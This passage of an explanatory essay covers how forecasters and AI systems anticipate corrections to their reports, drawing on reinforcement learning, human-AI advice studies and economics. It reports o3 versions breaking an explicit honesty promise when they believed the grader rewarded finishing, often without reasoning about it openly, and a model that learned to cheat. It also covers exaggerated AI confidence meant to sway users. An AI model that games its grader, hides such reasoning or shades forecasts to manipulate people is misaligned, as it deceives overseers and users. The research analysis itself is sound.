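Direct reward maximisation compares whole policies by the total reward each receives. If a supervisor changes some of a policy's actions, this affects that reward, so the policy with the highest reward takes the changes into account.

Q-learning instead estimates a value for each action in each situation:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the best action in the next situation,

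where γ is a discount on later rewards. After each step, the method updates the value of the action that the environment executed, whether or not the agent chose it. The formula also assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next. The rule for changing actions appears nowhere in it, so the solution is the same as it would be without any changes. An override affects which actions the agent gets to try, but not the value it learns for them. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning reaches this solution if it keeps experiencing every action in every situation.

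Sarsa uses the value of the next action instead of the value of the best one. Its behaviour depends on whether "next action" means the one the agent would choose or the one the environment executes, and in the second case there may be no solution. Earlier researchers had suggested that methods adapt to changes in their actions when they learn from their own current behaviour, and ignore them otherwise. Virtual Sarsa, the version that uses the action the agent would choose, is a counterexample because it learns from its own current behaviour and still ignores the changes.

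The same reasoning applies to forecasts if the report is the chosen action and the corrected forecast is the executed one. Suppose a Q-learner records the corrected forecast. It learns that 0.70 is the best forecast to be scored on, so it reports 0.70. The correction changes this to 0.81, and the learner keeps incurring the extra loss of 0.0127. If it records its raw report instead, the correction becomes part of the environment, and the learner learns to report 0.62. Langlois and Everitt make this point about actions in general, provided that the change to the action depends only on what the policy would do in the present situation.

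A developer could therefore score the corrected forecast and still get honest raw reports, but the corrected forecast would be wrong whenever the correction was wrong. Langlois and Everitt value methods that ignore changes because agents trained with them don't learn to get around supervision. However, these agents also don't learn to avoid damage to themselves. The language-model training that Turtel and colleagues used credits rewards to the text the model wrote, so by this reasoning it is one of the methods that adapt to changes.

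### Reward from the decision, including the human response

When a person reads the forecast before deciding, their response acts as the correction. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and moves 40% of the way towards the AI's number. If the evidence supports 0.7, the AI has to report 1.0 to bring them to 0.7. A system rewarded on the person's final answer would learn to exaggerate, reporting 1.0 for every belief of 0.7 or higher.

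Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, produced this kind of exaggeration on purpose. They used four tasks, each with 32 two-way questions:

- choosing the period of a painting
- choosing which American city a photograph shows
- detecting sarcasm in comments from the website Reddit
- judging a person's income level from census data.

Participants answered, saw the advice with its confidence, and could then revise their answer. The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and it was roughly calibrated.

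In the first round of data, which came from 49 to 79 people per task, participants changed their answers only about half the time. On the paintings, advice that was right 90% of the time raised their accuracy from 64% to just 76%. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find a better way to present the advice's confidence. The resulting formula multiplies the log odds of the favoured answer by one number and adds another. If the added number is 1, for example, even the least certain advice is shown with at least 73% confidence. The formula never changes which answer the advice favours, and anyone who knows the formula can recover the original confidence as long as the multiplier is positive.

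They then recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. A repeat in Britain, with 50 people for each of two tasks, gave these differences between exaggerated and original advice:

| Task | Final accuracy | Share of answers that people changed |
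|---|---|---|
| Paintings | +8.5 points | +10 points |
| Cities | +1.7 points | +17 points |
| Both together | +5.2 points | +14 points |

Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

The benefit depends on the advice being more accurate than the people who receive it. If their errors are independent, the advice is right in about 84% of disagreements over paintings but only 57% of those over sarcasm, where the advice was less accurate and people were more accurate. Persuading someone to follow the advice therefore helps much more with the paintings. Vodrahalli and colleagues did find larger gains on the two tasks with more accurate advice.

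*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) later found the opposite effect. In the experiment, 126 people used an AI that identified cities from photographs with 70% accuracy. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| AI's average confidence | People's gain in accuracy | Share of AI suggestions adopted |
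|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 40% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 57% |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 70% |

In both studies, people followed confident advice more often, but the studies differ on whether this helped them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people accepted 41% of the AI's mistakes when it was overconfident, compared with 28% when it was calibrated.

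Vodrahalli and colleagues also warn that users may adapt to exaggerated advice, and say their method is not currently suitable for practical use. Their participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Li and colleagues tested what happens when people can notice it. Without help, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. In a second experiment, with another 126 people, they disclosed the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence and gave feedback on each answer during practice. This time 74% recognised overconfidence, and fewer followed bad advice. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less, rejected more of its good advice, and did no better overall. If a developer exaggerates an AI's confidence to get people to follow its advice, those who find out may follow it less than they did before.

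With enough experience, users might learn what an AI's confidence levels really mean. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how hard this is. Someone with five levels of confidence in their own judgement, using an AI with ten, may have to learn the right response to each of 50 combinations. The problem is much easier if the two kinds of confidence are *aligned*, meaning that the predicted event never becomes less likely as both rise. The user then needs to learn only five thresholds for the AI's confidence, one for each level of their own.

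Exaggerating forecasts by a strictly increasing formula keeps them in the same order, so it preserves alignment and makes learning no harder in principle. But it changes the threshold at which a user should act. Once the √3 formula comes into use, a user who has learned to act when the AI reports more than 0.75 will act when the original forecast is above about 0.65, until they have seen enough bad outcomes to adjust. The benefit that Vodrahalli and colleagues found comes from users' habits, which experience could change. If they changed, a system trained on the old habits would be exaggerating for no reason.

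### A correction refitted between training rounds

Suppose the developer scores corrected forecasts and an analyst refits the correction map after each training round. The map is fixed within a round, so training pushes the model to invert it. As shown earlier, the model already inverts a map that fits its last batch of reports, so training on the refitted map doesn't push it back towards honest reporting.

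A model with a stake in decisions may also gain by influencing the next correction map. For example, the investment adviser from the section on calibration tests could be an AI system that earns a reward for each purchase. The asset has a 0.2 chance of rising on half of all days and a 0.8 chance on the rest, and the client buys when the corrected forecast is at least 0.6.

- If the system reports 0.8 every day, the client buys every day in the first round. The asset rises on only half of those days, so the refitted map turns 0.8 into 0.5, and the client stops buying. Over two rounds, the client buys on 50% of days.
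- If it reports 0.6 on 75% of days, in the proportions that keep it calibrated, refitting changes nothing, and the client buys on 75% of days in both rounds.

Training on one round at a time favours the crude exaggeration, which the analyst soon corrects. A developer who compares systems over both rounds will instead favour the calibrated pooling, which no correction can undo.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning systems pick up incentives of this kind. An incentive is *hidden* in the paper's sense if some behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as though it would not. Changing the learning method can reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same.

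One of their tests is a prediction problem with two targets that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training almost never produced models that made this sacrifice, but *population-based training* often did. This method trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Models that had made their own later predictions easier scored well when the method compared them, so it copied them. The problem grew with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

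Limiting a learner to immediate rewards doesn't always solve the problem. In another test, cooperating lowered the immediate reward by 0.5 and raised the reward at the next step by 1. Q-learning that counted only the immediate reward should never have cooperated, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its last action, so it usually cooperated just after having cooperated, and it credited the new action with the reward from the old one. A forecaster whose reports pass through a refitted correction could make a similar error, because when it shaded its reports, the correction would usually have been fitted to reports it had already shaded.

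Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed its audience. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also shifted users' interests and the mix of users faster. As a remedy, they rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner inherited the results of another's behaviour. This nearly eliminated the problem in most simple tests but did not work for the recommender.

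Even without population-based training, a developer who trains on raw Brier scores but keeps whichever version does best after correction is selecting for reports that suit the correction.

### Hudson's four routes

Hudson asks how a forecasting model could come to exploit its influence on outcomes if the developer never trains it to do so directly, and lists four routes:

1. The model searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, either because the developer built it that way or because it learned to.
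2. Some selection pressure other than ordinary training favours influential forecasts, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
3. The model learns only from historical data, where its forecasts can't change anything, and then behaves differently in a setting where it knows they can.
4. Developers produce powerful models by some process other than gradual updates based on the error.

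The first three routes could also lead to pre-distortion. A model that searches over reports can include the correction in its calculation as soon as it has information about the correction. Companies apply selection pressure when they keep the forecasting system with the best corrected scores. The third route matters most for models like those of Turtel and colleagues, because training on raw scores doesn't expose them to corrections and so doesn't determine how they will respond to one later.

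### Habits from training and beliefs about the grader

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to tell whether a system is responding to a correction or was only shaped by one. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Likewise, a training process adapts to a new environment, while the finished policy generally doesn't. By this standard, a forecaster that still reports 0.62 after the √3 formula is removed is like the thermostat, and its compensation came from the training process.

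This distinction can be less clear for large language models, because they can reason about a reward that a prompt describes, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the Confidence Game. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about a grader also affect models when the prompt doesn't describe the grader's preferences. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and compared the copies' behaviour.

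They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

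The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the late version also sided more with the grader's supposed preferences about programming style, though the strength of this trend varied. In a separate comparison, a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat on its tasks shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

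This is the best evidence here that reward training can produce models that represent their grader and adjust their behavior to suit it. The models often acted on these beliefs without writing about them. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, the two o3 versions took the action that suited the grader in 39% to 42% of cases but reasoned openly about graders in only 30% to 32%. However, the experiments involved promises and code, not probabilities. Preferring whichever of two actions the grader rewards is also simpler than working out that a belief of 0.70 should be reported as 0.62.

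### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies trained a forecaster whose reports passed through a known correction map and then checked whether its raw reports had changed. Turtel and colleagues scored only raw forecasts, Vodrahalli and colleagues adjusted the advice after it was complete, and Højmark and colleagues didn't ask their models for probabilities.

A developer could run such a test with existing methods by training copies of one model on the same questions, scoring half the copies on their raw forecasts and the other half on their forecasts after applying the √3 formula. If the models compensated fully, the second group would report log odds about 0.58 (1/√3) times those of the first, and if they didn't compensate at all, the ratio would be 1. Each group would need several training runs because the results of Turtel and colleagues vary between runs.

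The developer could then remove the formula and tell the models it is gone. A ratio that stays at 0.58 would indicate a habit from training, while one that moves towards 1 would indicate reasoning about the correction. Højmark and colleagues' method could test the same thing without a prompt, using one set of documents about graders who score corrected forecasts and another about graders who score raw ones. The developer should also check whether the two groups rank events equally well. If the second group ranks them less well and its reports bunch at a few values, the training has probably taught it to pool.

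## How should a correction be designed when the forecaster anticipates it?

A designer who can predict how a forecaster will distort its report can ask for the forecaster's belief and apply the distortion on its behalf, as properization does for scores. This idea comes from the *revelation principle*, which economists usually credit to Roger Myerson (1979). *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses it to simplify the design of payments to forecasters. If a payment rule gives the forecaster a best report at every belief, some other rule pays the same amounts and makes honest reporting a best choice.

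### Distorting the report on the forecaster's behalf

In the opening section's example, the forecaster faces a Brier penalty and receives a bonus of 0.2 times its report, so its best report is its belief plus 0.1. The designer can instead ask for the belief, add 0.1, and calculate the penalty and the bonus from the sum. A forecaster who believes 0.60 then does best by stating 0.60, because the designer changes it to 0.70, the number the forecaster would otherwise have reported. The payments are the same as before, but readers of the stated number now see the forecaster's belief.

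For the √3 formula, the designer would divide the stated log odds by √3 before applying the formula. The two steps cancel, so the designer ends up scoring the raw report.

This method can't recover information lost to pooling. The designer can't enter a number above 1, so a forecaster who believes 0.92 receives the same payment for stating 0.92 or 0.99. Stating 0.92 is one of the forecaster's best choices, but the forecaster has no reason to prefer it to 0.99.

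The designer also has to know the forecaster's motives. With a bonus of 0.3 times the report, the forecaster's best report is their belief plus 0.15. A forecaster with that bonus who believes 0.45 and one with the smaller bonus who believes 0.50 both want the designer to enter 0.60. Asking forecasters about their bonus doesn't help, because each will give whatever answers lead to 0.60.

Finally, the designer must promise not to use all the information in the report, and keep that promise. In the earlier cheap-talk example, the forecaster wanted a decision 0.05 above its belief, and the decision maker chose between 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The decision maker could ask for the exact belief and promise to choose only from those three numbers. A forecaster who believes 0.40 could then safely report 0.40, and the decision would be 0.30. But after hearing 0.40, the decision maker would rather choose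 0.40, and a forecaster who expects it to do so will report 0.45.

### Responding less than the data justify

Commitment can also reduce the distortion itself. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), a decision maker gains by committing to respond less to reports than the data will later justify.

As in *Muddled Information*, forecasters differ in their natural report, η, and in their gaming ability, γ, or readiness to exaggerate. The decision maker puts a weight β on reports, and forecasters exaggerate more when the weight is higher:

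report = η + βγ

decision = β × report + a constant.

The decision maker wants the decision to equal η. Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. With the best constant, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. Part of this error would remain even if the decision maker made the best possible use of the reports, and the rest comes from using them less well than that.

| Weight on reports | Error from muddled reports | Error from a poor fit | Total |
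|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

A weight of 1 is right for reports that forecasters made when nothing depended on the reports. If an analyst then starts using that weight, forecasters exaggerate, and the decisions are no better than if the analyst had ignored the reports. If the analyst refits the weight to each new batch of reports, it changes to 0.50, then 0.80, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68, where refitting to the reports that forecasters make in response gives the same weight again.

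The decision maker does better with a weight of 0.59 than with 0.68. The fit is best at 0.68 and the error curve is flat there, so a slightly lower weight hardly worsens the fit. But even a small reduction in the weight reduces exaggeration, which makes the reports more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below any positive weight at which refitting would settle.

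The analyst will be tempted to abandon a weight of 0.59 because 0.74 will fit the reports better. Switching would reduce the error to 0.258 on the reports already received, but the error would rise to 0.370 once forecasters expected a weight of 0.74. An overseer who refuses an honest report of 0.60 to protect an approval bar of 0.70 is similarly tempted to abandon the bar.

Under-responding helps here because forecasters differ in gaming ability. If they all exaggerated equally, the decision maker could subtract the exaggeration and lose no information. Frankel and Kartik find a similar benefit when reports bunch at the top of a limited scale, as probabilities can. The reduction in weight should usually be modest. When the two traits are uncorrelated, the best weight is always more than 79% of the weight refitting would reach.

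This may be impossible when many decision makers act separately. Frankel and Kartik give the example of colleges that use test scores. A single college that ignored part of the information in scores would choose its students less well than its rivals, and would barely change how much students prepare for the test.

### When the analyst chooses which variables to keep

A correction can give people a reason to misreport even when they want exactly what the analyst wants. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) show this in *The Model Selection Curse* for procedures that drop a variable unless it seems to matter enough. Analysts use such procedures to avoid fitting noise.

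For example, suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 for non-smokers and 11 for smokers. A clinic doesn't know these doses and has one past record for each group. Each record has an 80% chance of being 1 too low and a 20% chance of being 4 too high, so it is right on average. The clinic gives the two groups different doses only if their records differ by at least 5. Otherwise it gives everyone the average of the two records.

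The records differ by that much only when the smoker's record is 15 and the non-smoker's is 9, which happens 16% of the time. Otherwise the clinic ignores what a new patient says about smoking. A smoker who understands this should think only about the case in which the answer matters. In that case, an honest answer leads to a dose of 15, which is 4 too high, and a false one leads to a dose of 9, which is only 2 too low. The smoker does better by claiming not to smoke. Non-smokers truthfully say the same thing, so both groups give the same answer.

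Eliaz and Spiegler named this after the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize's value. Here the clinic tends to use the variable when it has overestimated the variable's effect. They prove that honesty is optimal in their model if the records contain no noise, if the clinic never drops the variable, or if errors of any given size are equally likely to be too high or too low.

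Reducing the estimated effect doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. If the clinic shrinks the difference between the doses from 6 to 1 around the same average, it gives smokers 12.5 and non-smokers 11.5, and a smoker still does slightly better by lying. Larger samples don't necessarily restore honesty either if the threshold stays at 5, although the records would then almost never differ by that much, so a lie would hardly ever affect the dose. Analysts normally lower such thresholds as samples grow, but Eliaz and Spiegler leave open whether they do so fast enough.

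Recalibration could create the same incentive. Suppose an analyst asks forecasters whether a question falls within their specialty, and corrects specialists differently only if their past records differ enough from those of other forecasters. A few unusual outcomes could make the correction for specialists too large, and a specialist who wants the corrected forecast to be accurate might then say that the question is outside their specialty.

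### Measuring the distortion separately

Outcomes alone can't separate poor judgement from deliberate shading, but asking about events with known probabilities can.

Experimenters developed this method because ordinary scores lead people who dislike risk to misreport. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success and receives 100 × (1 − squared error). An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers it.

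*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) corrects for such preferences. Its *Experimental Instructions* describe 100 questions about whether a share price ended the year within a given range, followed by 20 about rolls of two ten-sided dice. Participants can calculate the dice probabilities, so if someone reports 65% for an outcome with a 75% chance, the researchers can read a 65% report from the same person about a share price as a belief of 75%.

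An earlier version by Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, measured distortion through choices between gambles. The correction made little difference. Among the 18 participants whose choices gave a usable map, reports differed from corrected beliefs by 3.6 percentage points on average. Reports averaged 60.8% and corrected beliefs 60.3%.

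Pooling, in which people with different beliefs give the same report, is harder to correct. According to *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015), the 93 participants in the 2009 experiment reported exactly 50% for known probabilities 15.3% of the time, when honest reporting would have produced that answer 5% of the time. The paper attributes this to *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. In a simple case of its model, a loss relative to what the person expected hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Someone who believes 0.8 then reports 0.67, which researchers can reverse. But everyone with a belief between 1/3 and 2/3 reports 0.5, the only report that removes all risk.

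They prevent the pooling by changing the payments. They count any payment below the one for reporting 50% as a loss, and halve those losses for someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains. This offsets the person's loss aversion, so honest reporting is optimal again. In their experiment, a single adjustment based on earlier estimates for the general population worked as well as one fitted to each participant.

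### What if people know about the measurement?

The instructions for the dice experiment did not mention any later correction, and participants answered the share-price questions before they saw the dice. Whether knowing about the correction would have mattered depends on what they wanted.

The experiment paid participants based on their raw reports, so someone who cared only about the money would have had no reason to adjust their reports for the correction. Paying based on the corrected numbers would have defeated the method. Suppose a cautious forecaster believes the probability is 0.80 but prefers to be scored on 0.70. If a map turns 0.70 back into 0.80 before scoring, the forecaster will instead report whatever number the map turns into 0.70.

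A forecaster with a stake in how others read its forecasts could manipulate the measurement. Reporting 0.65 for a dice outcome with a 0.75 chance adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty, and the analyst would then read every later report of 0.65 as 0.75.

Changing the payments avoids this second step, but the designer needs to know how the forecaster feels about risk. A forecaster who values an amount of money at its square root and has a belief of 0.75 will report about 0.69 under the score above. Paying this forecaster the square of the score makes honesty optimal. Liu and Saona give the corresponding conditions for exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion. They also prove that a fixed payment rule that works for every degree of risk aversion in that model can reveal little more than whether the belief is above or below 50%.

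Sandroni and Shmaya describe a way around this limit, which is to pay forecasters by lottery. The forecaster receives one of two fixed amounts, and a better score raises the chance of receiving the larger one. Anyone who prefers more money then wants the highest expected score, whatever their attitude to risk. The method may work less well in practice, since Sonnemans and Offerman cite a 1999 experiment in which lottery payments apparently failed to make people behave as if they were indifferent to risk.

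The designer can also spend money on a small independent check. In an example from Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), *Elicitability*, a drug company has estimated the share of patients a drug helps, and a regulator can test the drug on one random patient. One patient is far too few to estimate the share, but the company does best by reporting its honest average estimate if it is scored against that patient's result. The payment based on this score must be large enough to outweigh whatever the company gains from a favourable report.

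### Optimism in project estimates

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells British officials to correct forecasts for public projects by raising estimated costs and timescales and lowering estimated benefits, because estimates tend to be too optimistic. Organisations should base the size of this *optimism bias* adjustment on their own past forecast errors or those of similar bodies. Those without such evidence can use the percentages for general types of project in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*.

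A sponsor who wants approval has a reason to anticipate the correction. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes an imaginary project with an initial cost of £2 million, which stops being worthwhile if that cost exceeds £2.582 million. Suppose the organisation adds 35% to initial costs. An honest estimate of £2 million becomes £2.7 million, and the project looks like a loss. If the sponsor lowers the estimate to £1.9 million, the corrected cost is £2.565 million and the project looks worthwhile.

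If sponsors always offset the adjustment, refitting it leads to the kind of escalation described earlier. Suppose projects really cost £120 million and sponsors want the adjusted figure to be £100 million. They first submit £100 million, and the organisation learns to add 20%. They then submit £83 million, the organisation learns to add 44%, and they next submit £69 million.

Two of the Treasury's rules affect this incentive. The government normally holds the adjustment in a central reserve instead of giving it to the project, so a sponsor who submits a low estimate may be penalized by having to manage with a low budget. But officials also reduce the adjustment as they identify and prevent specific risks. This makes sense if the risks have really fallen, but it also gives sponsors a reason to exaggerate how much they have fallen.

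The Green Book's discussion of optimism bias doesn't address whether officials lower their estimates because they expect an adjustment. Past errors alone can't show whether they do, but comparing unadjusted estimates for similar projects before and after a change in the adjustment percentage would help. Organisations also need to keep the unadjusted estimates because, if they measure errors only in successfully adjusted ones, they will find no bias and may wrongly conclude that they can stop adjusting.

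### Moderating teachers' grades

England applied a much stronger correction in 2020, when the government cancelled school exams because of Covid-19. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For large groups, the exam regulator, Ofqual, predicted the spread of grades from the school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment. It then used the teachers' rankings to decide who got which grade. For very small groups, it relied on the teachers' grades.

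The correction therefore gave teachers' grades no weight in large groups. Raising every pupil by one grade would have changed nothing, and moving one pupil up the ranking moved another down. In very small groups, the correction left inflated grades unchanged. Inflation could help pupils and had little direct downside, although teachers had professional reasons to be honest.

Ofqual's model lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, the school-leaving grades that universities use for admission. After a public outcry, the government abandoned the model within days and let pupils keep their teacher's grade if it was higher. Teachers who had graded generously therefore helped their pupils after all, and they would have had more reason to do so if they had expected the reversal.

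The lowered grades don't show that teachers inflated their submissions in anticipation of moderation. Teachers may instead have judged how pupils would do on a good day. Better evidence would come from teachers who knew in advance whether Ofqual would moderate their group, but Ofqual published the full model only on results day.

### Publishing or hiding the correction

Whether to publish a correction depends partly on how it is meant to work. A promise to under-respond helps only if forecasters know about it. They exaggerate according to the weight they expect, so a secret promise doesn't change their reports, and the decision maker then does best by fitting those reports as well as possible. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the weight returns to 0.68 and the error to 0.318, the same as without commitment.

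When interests are aligned, publishing the result of a correction also lets people protect themselves from its mistakes. A patient who sees that the clinic would give smokers a dose of 15 and non-smokers a dose of 9 can give whichever answer leads to the better dose, or preferably tell the clinic that both doses look wrong. If the procedure is hidden, the patient has to guess which answer to give, and the clinic's records may fill with false answers.

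Keeping the correction secret makes more sense when the forecaster wants to influence the decision, as in strategic classification, but the secret is hard to keep. A sponsor who sees one estimate before and after adjustment can work out the percentage correction.

It is easier to hide which questions the analyst will use to measure the distortion. If these are questions with known probabilities, such as dice questions, a forecaster who recognises them can distort only those answers and mislead the analyst about everything else. If the analyst mixes them among similar-looking questions, the forecaster can't treat them differently. The analyst can then publish the method, because the fitted map will undo any one-to-one distortion that the forecaster applies equally to every question.
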